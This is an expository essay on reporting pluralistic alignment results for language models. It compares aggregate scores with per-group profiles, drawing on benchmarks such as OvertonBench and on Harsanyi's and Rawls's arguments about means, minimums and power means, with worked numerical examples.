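# Reporting pluralistic alignment results: one aggregate score or a profile by group

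## What a pluralistic alignment score measures

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values. It starts from the fact that people's values differ and often conflict. Most of the work concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train these models on human feedback. People rate or compare candidate answers, and training shifts the model toward the ones they preferred. When raters disagree, standard methods fit the model to something close to an average preference. Researchers in pluralistic alignment treat the disagreement as information worth keeping, and they evaluate a model by how well it serves people who disagree with one another.

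*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Some residents want a broad expansion, some want an expansion with exemptions, and some want to keep the access they have now. Better traffic data would help all of them, but they would still have to decide how to weigh quiet streets against easy access by car.

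This kind of disagreement extends well beyond politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want secular comfort. In the paper's survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four replies to each everyday prompt. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost uniformly toward secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

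### Three targets for an evaluation

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a good response to disagreement before scoring anything. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, defines three targets, and later benchmarks and surveys have kept its terms.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. The roadmap defines a reasonable answer as one for which the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or one that significant parts of the population would agree with. On the car-free streets question, a response that sets out all three positions has a coverage of 3/3, and one that mentions only the two kinds of expansion has 2/3. A model could raise its coverage by listing every imaginable view, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage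 with validity, the share of the views in a response that people actually support.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with human raters. Their 1,208 US participants each answered three contested questions from a pool of 60, then read eight models' responses and rated from 1 to 5 how far each represented their own perspective. The researchers sorted participants into viewpoint groups based on how they voted on one another's statements. A response covers a viewpoint if the group holding it gives the response an average rating of at least 4. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered every viewpoint on every question would score 1.

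Converting ratings to scores involves a choice. Under the paper's formal definition, a viewpoint is covered when most of its holders feel represented, but the working rule uses their average rating. Suppose five people share a viewpoint and give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. Three of the five feel fully represented, so the viewpoint is covered under the formal definition, but the average is only 3.4, so it counts as missed under the working rule.

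Steerable pluralism means following a specified perspective. For example, a user might tell the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the evaluator would check whether its answer on car-free streets consistently does so. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a common format for such tests. The model receives a moral scenario, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a perspective, such as the right to life, and must decide whether the perspective supports the act, opposes it or does neither. In a demographic version, the model must predict the answer that a given group most often chose. A change in the model's output is weak evidence of success, since the model may be acting out a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing the model's answers, with and without the instruction, to the group's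 real answers, and counting the steering as successful only if it brings the model's answers closer to the group's.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Suppose 50% of residents favor broad expansion, 30% favor expansion with exemptions and 20% favor the status quo. A model that answers the question many times should produce the three positions in those proportions. One measure of the error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the model's shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the differences are 30, 15 and 15 points, and the distance is 0.30. Another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is also zero when the distributions match and grows as they differ more.

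A distributional score also depends on whose answers serve as the reference. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between two options. In one group 80% prefer the first option, and in the other 20% do. A model that gets the groups backwards, predicting 20% and 80%, still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. Its distance from the population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. An evaluator who pools the answers before scoring cannot detect that error afterwards.

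The same outputs can score differently depending on the target and on exactly what the evaluator counts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) applies both coverage and Jensen–Shannon divergence to machine-written reviews. When assigned personas, Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 98.0% of the topic clusters found in human reviews, with a divergence of 0.11. Every model covered a considerably smaller share of the perspectives that people took on those topics. A score of 0.75 on a pluralism benchmark is therefore close to meaningless unless the reader knows the target. It might mean that responses include three quarters of the reasonable views, or that the model picked the answer fitting the stated perspective three times in four.

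### How the roadmap classifies benchmarks

The three targets describe a model's behavior. Sorensen and colleagues also describe three types of benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. In all three types, the evaluator measures more than one objective and keeps the measurements separate.

A multi-objective benchmark scores each model on several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports all the scores. Evaluators may combine them into one number with what the roadmap calls a commensurating function, as long as they do so openly and still publish each separate score. A reader who dislikes the trade-off can then try a different one.

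A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can adopt different trade-offs when it is used. One operator might weight safety at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2, and another might want the reverse. The evaluator steers the model toward each weighting, scores it by that weighting, and adds up the scores. A model that behaves the same under both weightings scores lower than one that adapts.

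A jury-pluralistic benchmark starts from people. Each member of a jury of annotators has a rating for every response, and a "welfare function" combines the jury's ratings of that response into one number. It would be easy to cite the roadmap as authority for a particular way of combining them, but Sorensen and colleagues do not prescribe one. They offer a family of functions as an example:

w = ( (1/n) · Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

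Here n is the number of jurors, jᵢ is juror i's rating, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary mean, which they label utilitarian. At α = 1 the geometric mean replaces the formula. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the jury's lowest rating, which they associate with John Rawls. They also mention counting the jurors whose rating passes a threshold. A benchmark fits the definition whether it averages the jury's ratings or takes the lowest one.

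The roadmap cautions that some welfare functions let a majority override everyone else, and that all of them assume one person's rating is comparable with another's. The definition of a multi-objective benchmark requires evaluators to report every component, but the definition for a jury requires only that they measure each juror explicitly.

### From judgments to a table

All these evaluations start from individual judgments. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each read five model responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated every response on a five-point scale for five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response gave different ratings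 in 85.3% of cases, and some of the differences were between groups. Men, for example, rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. A response could also do well on one quality and badly on another. Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% also counted as toxic.

To make the judgments easier to read, evaluators sort them by model, group and value dimension. A group is a set of people whose judgments the evaluator scores separately. Evaluators may define it by demography, country or a shared viewpoint. A value dimension is a quality on which people score the model, such as helpfulness or safety. Each combination of a model, a group and a dimension forms a cell, which holds one score and the judgments behind it. A model's score profile is its full list of scores, one for each group or value dimension.

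These tables can become large. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 models on five dimensions across 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain, which makes 3,080 cells. Participants chatted with two anonymous models side by side and chose a winner or a tie on each dimension. For the overall ranking, the researchers estimated how many points each model would collect in a round-robin tournament against the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. Because the overall ranking gives each model a single place, it doesn't show that Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

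The headline score is the number that a developer or benchmark publishes as a model's result. It comes from an aggregation rule, which is a function that turns a score profile into one number, or many profiles into one ranking of models. The most familiar rules are means, and reports often give an "average" without specifying which of three means they used.

- The micro-average is the mean over all judgments, so a group counts in proportion to the number of judgments it supplied.
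- The population-weighted mean takes each group's score first and weights it by the group's share of the population.
- The equal-weight mean, also called the macro-average, counts every group's score the same, whatever the group's size.

The micro-average and the population-weighted mean match only when each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population, and many studies deliberately recruit samples where the shares differ. Petrova and colleagues gathered a similar number of comparisons from each group (1,848 to 2,636) so that small groups would have enough data, then adjusted the overall ranking using census shares.

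A response's coverage score can depend heavily on whether viewpoints are weighted equally or by population. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on a gun-control question. They consider a response that reflects only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%). Its coverage is 0.33 with equal weights, since it reflects two of the six viewpoints, and about 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by how many people hold it.

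The worst-group score is the lowest score in the profile, so it is calculated by averaging each group's scores first and then taking the minimum. *APPA* (2026), a paper on training models with feedback from several groups, uses this order. It averages each group's scores over all test questions, then takes the equal-weight mean and the minimum across groups. A jury benchmark of the kind in the roadmap combines the groups' ratings of each response first, which can give a different result. Suppose one group rates two responses 1 and 0, and another group rates them 0 and 1. Averaging within groups gives each group 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. Taking the lowest rating of each response first gives 0 both times, so the average is 0.

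### Four models and three winners

A small hypothetical example lets us compare the rules on the same data. Group 1 makes up 70% of the population, Group 2 makes up 20% and Group 3 makes up 10%. The only value dimension is acceptability, and a model's score for a group is the share of its responses that members of the group find acceptable. The first three columns of figures show the score profiles of four models, and each of the last three shows the result of applying an aggregation rule to those profiles.

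| Model | Group 1 (70%) | Group 2 (20%) | Group 3 (10%) | Population-weighted mean | Equal-weight mean | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.633 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.772 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.683 | 0.60 |

Model A's population-weighted mean is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.80. Its equal-weight mean is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.30) / 3 ≈ 0.633.

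The micro-average has no column because it depends on who took part in the study. If 1,000 judgments of each model come from the groups in proportion to their size, the micro-average equals the population-weighted mean and Model A leads with 0.80. If the evaluators instead collect 500 judgments from Group 1, 300 from Group 2 and 200 from Group 3, Model A falls to 0.72 and Model B leads with 0.766, even though neither model has changed.

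A different model comes first under each of the other three rules. Model A has the highest population-weighted mean, at 0.80 against 0.772 for Model B. Model B has the highest equal-weight mean, at 0.76, just ahead of Model C, and Model A is last. Model C has the highest worst-group score, at 0.75, which is 0.01 above Model B, and Model A is last again with 0.30.

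## Averages and the harms they hide

A weighted mean multiplies each group's score by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_G·s_G

Here s₁ is the model's score for Group 1, w₁ is that group's weight, and G is the number of groups. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The micro-average, the population-weighted mean and the equal-weight mean all use this formula with different weights.

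Sums of this kind are the usual choice. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares two ways of settling value conflicts, reports that most attempts to aggregate values in AI use either a sum or a majority vote. The weighted mean is easy to compute, and every group with a positive weight counts toward it. If one such group's score rises and no other score falls, the mean rises. As long as every group rates the same responses, the evaluator can average over responses first or groups first and get the same result, whereas the order can change the worst-group score.

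### Harsanyi's argument for adding

There is also a philosophical argument for adding, from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Choosing a chatbot is a lottery in this sense, since nobody knows in advance which answers it will give. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, the theorem has three premises:

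1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. That is, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
2. The overall ranking, which covers everyone together, obeys expected utility theory as well.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto principle.

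The overall value of a lottery is therefore the sum of the individuals' expected utilities, provided we scale each person's utilities suitably.

A case with two people shows why the premises lead to a sum. Outcome X gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0. Outcome Y does the reverse, and outcome Z gives both of them 0.5. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss is as good as Z for each of them. By the Pareto principle, it is then as good as Z overall. The overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, so the value of the toss, and therefore of Z, must lie halfway between the values of X and Y. A sum satisfies this requirement, since X, Y and Z all add up to 1. The minimum doesn't, because it gives X and Y a value of 0 and Z a value of 0.5.

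Each premise has critics. Some object to the first because people don't always behave as expected utility theory requires. Maurice Allais constructed pairs of gambles for which many people's choices fit no assignment of utilities, and philosophers still disagree about whether those choices are irrational.

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) identifies his objection as the start of a long line of criticism. Suppose X and Y are equally good overall. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than picking X. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. If he is right, the overall ranking should not obey the theory even if every individual's ranking does.

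The Pareto premise faces two objections. Greaves points out that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject it. The coin toss is certain to leave one person with everything and the other with nothing, while Z leaves them equal, yet the premise treats the two as equally good. The other objection, which Mongin (2016) calls "spurious unanimity", concerns disagreements about facts. Two groups might both want a school to adopt a new chatbot, one because it wants more religious content in the answers and expects the chatbot to provide it, the other because it wants less and expects less. They agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) argue that it does not extend well to settings where people assign their own probabilities.

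For model evaluation, I think spurious unanimity is less worrying than the equality objection, which applies in full. Raters usually judge responses they have already read, so they have little room to disagree about what the model will write, although they may still disagree about the effects of its advice. The theorem is also useful when its premises don't hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when they nearly hold, the overall ranking is still approximately a weighted sum.

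The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so even someone who accepts all three premises can't derive a headline score from it. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide that person's weight by ten, the overall ranking stays the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about a version of the theorem for very large populations, where equal weights don't follow unless the scale of the utilities has a meaning of its own.

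A related dispute concerns what Harsanyi's theorem adds up. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem contains no independent notion of individual utility and so "asserts a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent rankings of lotteries, and they might not measure how well off people are. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory, so there was no such scale for Harsanyi's utilities to misrepresent. This reply supports adding utilities derived from rankings of lotteries, but ratings from 1 to 5 are not derived that way, so whether evaluators can add them is a separate question.

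Harsanyi's second argument does supply weights. He asked which outcome a rational person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the example with four models, such a person has a 70% chance of being in Group 1, 20% of being in Group 2 and 10% of being in Group 3. Their chance of finding a random response from Model A acceptable is 0.80, which is the population-weighted mean. John Rawls thought a person in this position would look at the worst case instead, which leads to the worst-group score.

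AI researchers have also cited the theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this argument and replies that even those who accept the sum as an ideal may often do better with a different rule in practice.

### What the weights estimate

The choice of weights determines what the average measures. The micro-average estimates the result of a randomly chosen judgment in the study. The population-weighted mean estimates how a randomly chosen member of the population would judge the model, provided the raters in each group are representative of that group. The equal-weight mean corresponds to picking a group at random from the evaluator's list and then picking a member of that group. It is the natural choice for measuring how the model does across communities, regardless of their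 size.

Model A shows how much this matters. Its scores are the same in both rows below, and only the weights change.

| Weights | Group 1 (score 0.90) | Group 2 (score 0.70) | Group 3 (score 0.30) | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Equal | 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.30 | 1/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.233 | 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.633 |

With population weights, Group 1 contributes 0.63 of Model A's overall score of 0.80. With equal weights, it contributes less than half of the total, and the overall score falls to 0.633. A reader who sees 0.80 in one report and 0.633 in another could easily conclude that the model had got worse.

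Equal weights also have a problem, because they depend on how the evaluator defines the groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one's opinion changes. Splitting Group 3 into two halves that both score 0.30 lowers Model A's equal-weight mean to (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.55. Splitting Group 1 instead raises it to 0.70. The population-weighted mean stays at 0.80 in both cases because each half carries half the original group's weight.

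Population weights require groups that don't overlap and together include everyone. Evaluators often report results by both age and gender, so a single weighted mean over all those groups would count a young woman twice. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that no average is correct for every purpose, and that the choice should depend on what the evaluator claims to measure.

### Small weights

The most familiar way for a mean to hide harm is to give the harmed group little weight. In the four-model example, Group 1 has seven times the weight of Group 3, so a gain of 0.01 for Group 1 offsets a loss of 0.07 for Group 3 (0.7 × 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007). If an update to Model A made both changes, Group 1's score would rise from 0.90 to 0.91, Group 3's would fall from 0.30 to 0.23, and the population-weighted mean would stay at 0.80.

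Even if Group 3 found none of the model's responses acceptable, the mean would fall by only 0.03, and a rise for Group 1 from 0.90 to about 0.943 would offset that. A group that supplied no judgments has a weight of zero in the micro-average, so harm to that group cannot affect the score.

This kind of trade requires larger gains for the other groups when the weights are equal, but it is still possible. A model that scores 1.00, 0.90 and 0.00 for the three groups has the same equal-weight mean as Model A, 0.633.

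In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in trained models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with about one billion parameters, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of responses where a person preferred one to the other. They used two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains feedback from more than 1,500 people, including conversations about values and controversial subjects. The second is the English part of Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from their five-country survey.

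The researchers scored the model by its preference margin, the log probability it assigns to the response a person preferred minus the log probability it assigns to the other response. In natural logarithms, the margin is about 0.69 when the model makes the preferred response twice as likely as the other, and about −0.69 when it makes it half as likely. They drew 425 test examples from each dataset, sorted them by the rater's education, and compared each education group's mean margin with the micro-average and the macro-average.

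On both datasets, some education groups had margins well above the micro-average and others had margins far below it. Groups with few comparisons tended to score below both averages, but their low scores had little effect on the micro-average because they supplied so few of the judgments. The macro-average gave these groups more weight, which Imai and colleagues describe as only a partial correction.

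This is real evidence of the effect, but the test is narrow. It covers one small model and one demographic attribute, and dividing 425 examples by education leaves the smallest groups' means uncertain. A preference margin is also a measure of the model's probabilities, so it doesn't show whether less-represented raters would be less satisfied with the answers.

### Cancellation and lost views

Errors can also cancel out, even when the groups are the same size. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model gets two equal groups backwards, and its errors of −0.6 for one group and +0.6 for the other average to zero.

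Errors can cancel even when the groups differ in size. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%. If a model underestimates support for an option by 0.05 in the large group and overestimates it by 0.45 in the small group, the total error is again zero (0.9 × −0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45). The small group's low weight makes the problem worse, because a slight error about the majority can hide a severe one about the minority.

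Evaluators can prevent this by measuring the distance between the model and each group before averaging. Every distance is zero or positive, so the distances can't cancel in the mean. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani, the mean of the two distances is 0.6. With the same group weights throughout, the total variation distance for the pooled population is never larger than the weighted mean of the groups' distances, so pooling the answers first either makes the model look better or leaves its result unchanged.

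Preference margins can also cancel in an average, because a margin is negative when the model favors the response the group rejected. A group's mean margin could be close to zero because all its margins are small, or because large positive margins on half of its comparisons offset large negative ones on the rest.

Even a distance in which errors can't cancel may fail to show that a model has dropped a minority view. In another hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a subgroup choose the first of three answers, 20% choose the second and 10% choose the third. A model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the prediction omits a view that one respondent in ten holds. A different model might predict 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives the same distance but includes all three views.

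This is the small-weight problem again, but among the answers within a single group. If a model moves a rare view's whole share to another answer and gets everything else right, the distance equals that share, so erasing a view that 2% of people hold gives a distance of only 0.02. Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, does distinguish the two models above. It is about 0.040 for the model that drops a view and 0.007 for the one that keeps all three. But someone who sees only the 0.040, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, would be unlikely to guess that a view was missing. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance, for each group where possible.

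### Compensation between values

The small-weight problem and cancellation both involve averaging over people or their answers. Compensation occurs when averaging over values, where a high score on one value makes up for a low score on another. A model that scores 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.45 on safety has the same mean, 0.70, as a model that scores 0.70 on both, but a user who needs safe answers would find the two models very different.

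A profile by group can still hide harm if each group's score is an average across dimensions, because a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. Suppose Group 1 gives a model 0.70 on both helpfulness and safety, while Group 3 gives it 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.45 on safety. Both groups average 0.70, so the model seems to treat them equally. Group 3's low safety score is visible only if the report gives each group's score on each dimension. Data that Ali and colleagues collected suggest that such combinations are common, since about a fifth of the responses their raters found emotionally aware also counted as toxic.

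The same thing happens when evaluators average over datasets. Imai and colleagues tested standard DPO and also proposed a new training method, MixDPO, which allows some preferences to be stronger than others. They used it to train Pythia-2.8B, another small model, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained model's responses with a baseline model's. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the trained model's response.

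| Training method | PRISM | Anthropic HH | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 51.09 | 69.29 | 60.19 |
| MixDPO, Gamma version | 62.29 | 58.24 | 60.27 |

Anthropic HH is a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On PRISM, the Gamma version of MixDPO gained 11.2 points, which is the improvement that the paper's abstract reports. On Anthropic HH it lost about 11 points. A mean of the two results would suggest that the new method changed nothing. The abstract's figure has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the dataset where this version did worse. (A fuller set of results in the paper's appendix puts the gain on PRISM at only about 5 points, with a similar loss on Anthropic HH.)

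### Two ways to weight coverage

OvertonBench, the coverage benchmark from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, is unusual in publishing both an equal-weight and a prevalence-weighted result for every model. In their gun-control example, one response scores 0.33 with equal weights and about 0.66 with prevalence weights.

The four viewpoints the response leaves out belong to about a third of participants, so it loses two thirds of the available points with equal weights and one third with prevalence weights. If it had represented only the call for stricter laws or only the mixed position, it would have scored 0.17 with equal weights in either case. With prevalence weights, it would have scored 0.61 for the call for stricter laws and 0.05 for the mixed position.

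The example matches the result for OpenAI's o4-mini on this question, 0.333 and 0.661. The other seven models scored zero under both versions.

On other questions, reporting only one version of the score would hide differences between models. On whether Russia is an ally, five of the eight models covered exactly half of the viewpoints, so each had an equal-weight score of 0.500. For three of the five, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the covered viewpoints belonged to only 6.8% of participants. For the other two, both Meta's Llama models, they belonged to 86.4%.

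The equal-weight score, which counts a viewpoint held by one person as much as one shared by dozens, looks strange on a question about gay conversion therapy. Three models covered 2 of the 13 viewpoints, for a score of 0.154, but 82% of participants held one of those two. About 60 people answered each question, so only about 11 people held the other 11 viewpoints.

The table gives the results for all 60 questions, statistically adjusted for each question's difficulty. The last row describes a hypothetical model that represents only the largest viewpoint on each question.

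| Model | Equal weights | Prevalence weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Largest viewpoint only | 0.169 | 0.524 |

With equal weights, every real model does at least twice as well as the hypothetical one, but the hypothetical model beats all of them except DeepSeek V3 when the weights follow prevalence, even though it ignores every minority. A developer who trained only for the prevalence-weighted score could therefore overtake seven of the eight models by serving only the largest group on each question.

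The comparison also shows that the real models often fail to represent the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree more about whether a response represents them, which would make it harder for the group's average rating to reach 4. Larger groups gave slightly higher ratings, though, with a correlation of 0.25 between a group's size and its average rating.

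DeepSeek R1 drops from second place with equal weights to seventh with prevalence weights. That pattern would fit a model that represents small groups better than large ones, but most gaps between models are too small to support a firm ranking. With equal weights, only Gemma 3-27B differs significantly from the average, scoring below it. With prevalence weights, Gemma 3-27B is again significantly below average, and DeepSeek V3 is significantly above it.

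DeepSeek V3's lead also depends on the mix of questions. Fifteen concern contested issues in US politics, and the other 45 cover subjects such as work, religion and family. On the political questions, DeepSeek V3's prevalence-weighted score is 0.271, half of o4-mini's 0.540. On the other 45 it scores 0.617 against o4-mini's 0.468, and it comes first overall because there are three times as many of them. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would lead by about 0.50 to 0.44.

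## Worst-group scores and the rules between mean and minimum

A weighted mean can hold steady, or even rise, while a group with a small weight does worse. The worst-group score has no weights. It is the lowest score in the profile:

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, s_G)

In the four-model example, this rule ranks Model C just ahead of Model B, and would still do so if Group 3 made up 1% of the population instead of 10%. Splitting a group can lower the worst-group score but never raise it, because at least one of the parts must score no higher than the whole. In small samples, random error also tends to push the lowest observed score below the lowest true one.

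The worst-group score reflects only the lowest-scoring group. Model A scores 0.70 for Group 2 and 0.30 for Group 3. If an update cut Group 2's score to 0.30, a fifth of the population would find far fewer responses acceptable, but the worst-group score would still be 0.30. Using the worst-group score also assumes that a score of 0.30 means the same thing in every group.

### The maximin argument

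Sorensen and colleagues associate the minimum with John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles free and rational people would accept from a starting point of equality. In this "original position", nobody knows what place in society they will occupy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties are given a list of conceptions of justice and choose the one that best serves their fundamental interests.

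One possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls's difference principle similarly requires social and economic inequalities to work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

Harsanyi attacked maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, with a tiny chance of dying in a crash. Harsanyi assumed no other risk of death, so the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death, while the worst outcome of the New York job is only tedium and low pay. Maximin therefore picks the New York job, however small the chance of a crash.

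Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separated maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defended the first without relying on the second. The distinction matters for model evaluation because the worst outcome of an uncertain choice may never happen, but the lowest-scoring group certainly exists, and its members will get the model's worst results whether they make up a tenth of the population or a thousandth.

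Rawls later accepted that maximin alone could not justify the difference principle. According to *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, a supplement to the encyclopedia entry, maximin is rational only when just one option is acceptable to someone who might end up worst off. If a second option also protects basic liberties and guarantees a decent minimum income, nobody faces a grave risk and the rule no longer applies. Rawls then relies mainly on reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of the worse off.

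Models B and C are a hard case for the minimum. Suppose 1,000 people, drawn from the groups in proportion to their size, each judge one response from each model. They find 772 of Model B's responses acceptable and 750 of Model C's. Model C gets one more acceptable response in Group 3, but two fewer in Group 2 and 21 fewer in Group 1. The minimum still ranks Model C first because of that one response in Group 3.

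If Group 3 would accept a score of 0.74, Rawls's condition for using maximin isn't met, because Models B and C are both acceptable. The maximin argument is much stronger against Model A, because members of Group 3 reject seven in ten of its responses. Reciprocity would still favor Model C over Model B, since under Model B the other groups gain by making Group 3 worse off. But Rawls proposed the difference principle for a society's basic economic institutions, and he defined the least advantaged by their income and wealth. Applying it to test scores is an analogy, and a weak one when the scores differ by 0.01.

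The rule Rawls called "restricted utility," a rival to his difference principle, may suit evaluators better. Under this rule, society guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes average utility. To apply it to models, evaluators would set a floor, drop every model that scores below it for any group, and rank the rest by their population-weighted means. With a floor of 0.70, only Models B and C remain, and Model B ranks first.

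Rawls's two objections to restricted utility also apply here. First, people will disagree about where to set the floor, and a floor of 0.30 would make Model A the winner. An evaluator can at least set the floor before testing any models. Second, the worst-off can still lose out above the floor. A model with scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 would have a mean of 0.825 and beat Model B, even though Group 3's score would be 0.04 lower.

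### Leximin

Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", first compares two models' lowest scores, as the minimum does. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. In ascending order, Model A's scores were 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 before its update and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90 after it. The worst-group score stayed the same, but leximin ranks the original higher because its second-lowest score is 0.70 rather than 0.30. Under leximin, a model that improves for one group without getting worse for any other always ranks above its earlier version.

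Leximin still ranks Model C above Model B because it compares the worst-group scores first, 0.75 against 0.74. Model C would win even if Model B scored 1.00 for both of the other groups. Exact ties are rare when scores come from hundreds of judgments, so leximin usually gives the same ranking as the minimum. It produces only a ranking, so it can't supply a headline score.

An evaluator could count small differences as ties. If scores within 0.02 of each other are tied, Model B beats Model C on the third comparison, 0.78 against 0.75. Unfortunately, rankings with this kind of tolerance can go in a circle. Take three models with two groups each:

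- Model X scores 0.74 and 0.90.
- Model Y scores 0.755 and 0.85.
- Model Z scores 0.77 and 0.80.

X ties with Y on the lowest score and beats it on the other, and Y beats Z in the same way. But Z beats X outright because its lowest score is 0.03 higher.

### Power means

The mean and the minimum are two members of a larger family of rules, the power means:

M_p = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + w_G·s_G^p)^(1/p)

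This is the roadmap's welfare function for juries, with weights added and p in place of 1 − α. The lower p is, the more low scores count. The result is the weighted mean at p = 1 and the geometric mean at p = 0. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score for any nonzero weights.

With population weights, Model A's geometric mean is 0.90^0.7 × 0.70^0.2 × 0.30^0.1 ≈ 0.767, and Model B's is 0.78^0.7 × 0.76^0.2 × 0.74^0.1 ≈ 0.772. Model A leads by 0.80 to 0.772 on the arithmetic mean (p = 1), but Model B is ahead on the geometric mean (p = 0).

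| Model | p = 1 (mean) | p = 0 (geometric mean) | p = −1 (harmonic mean) | p = −10 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.378 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.720 | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.60 |

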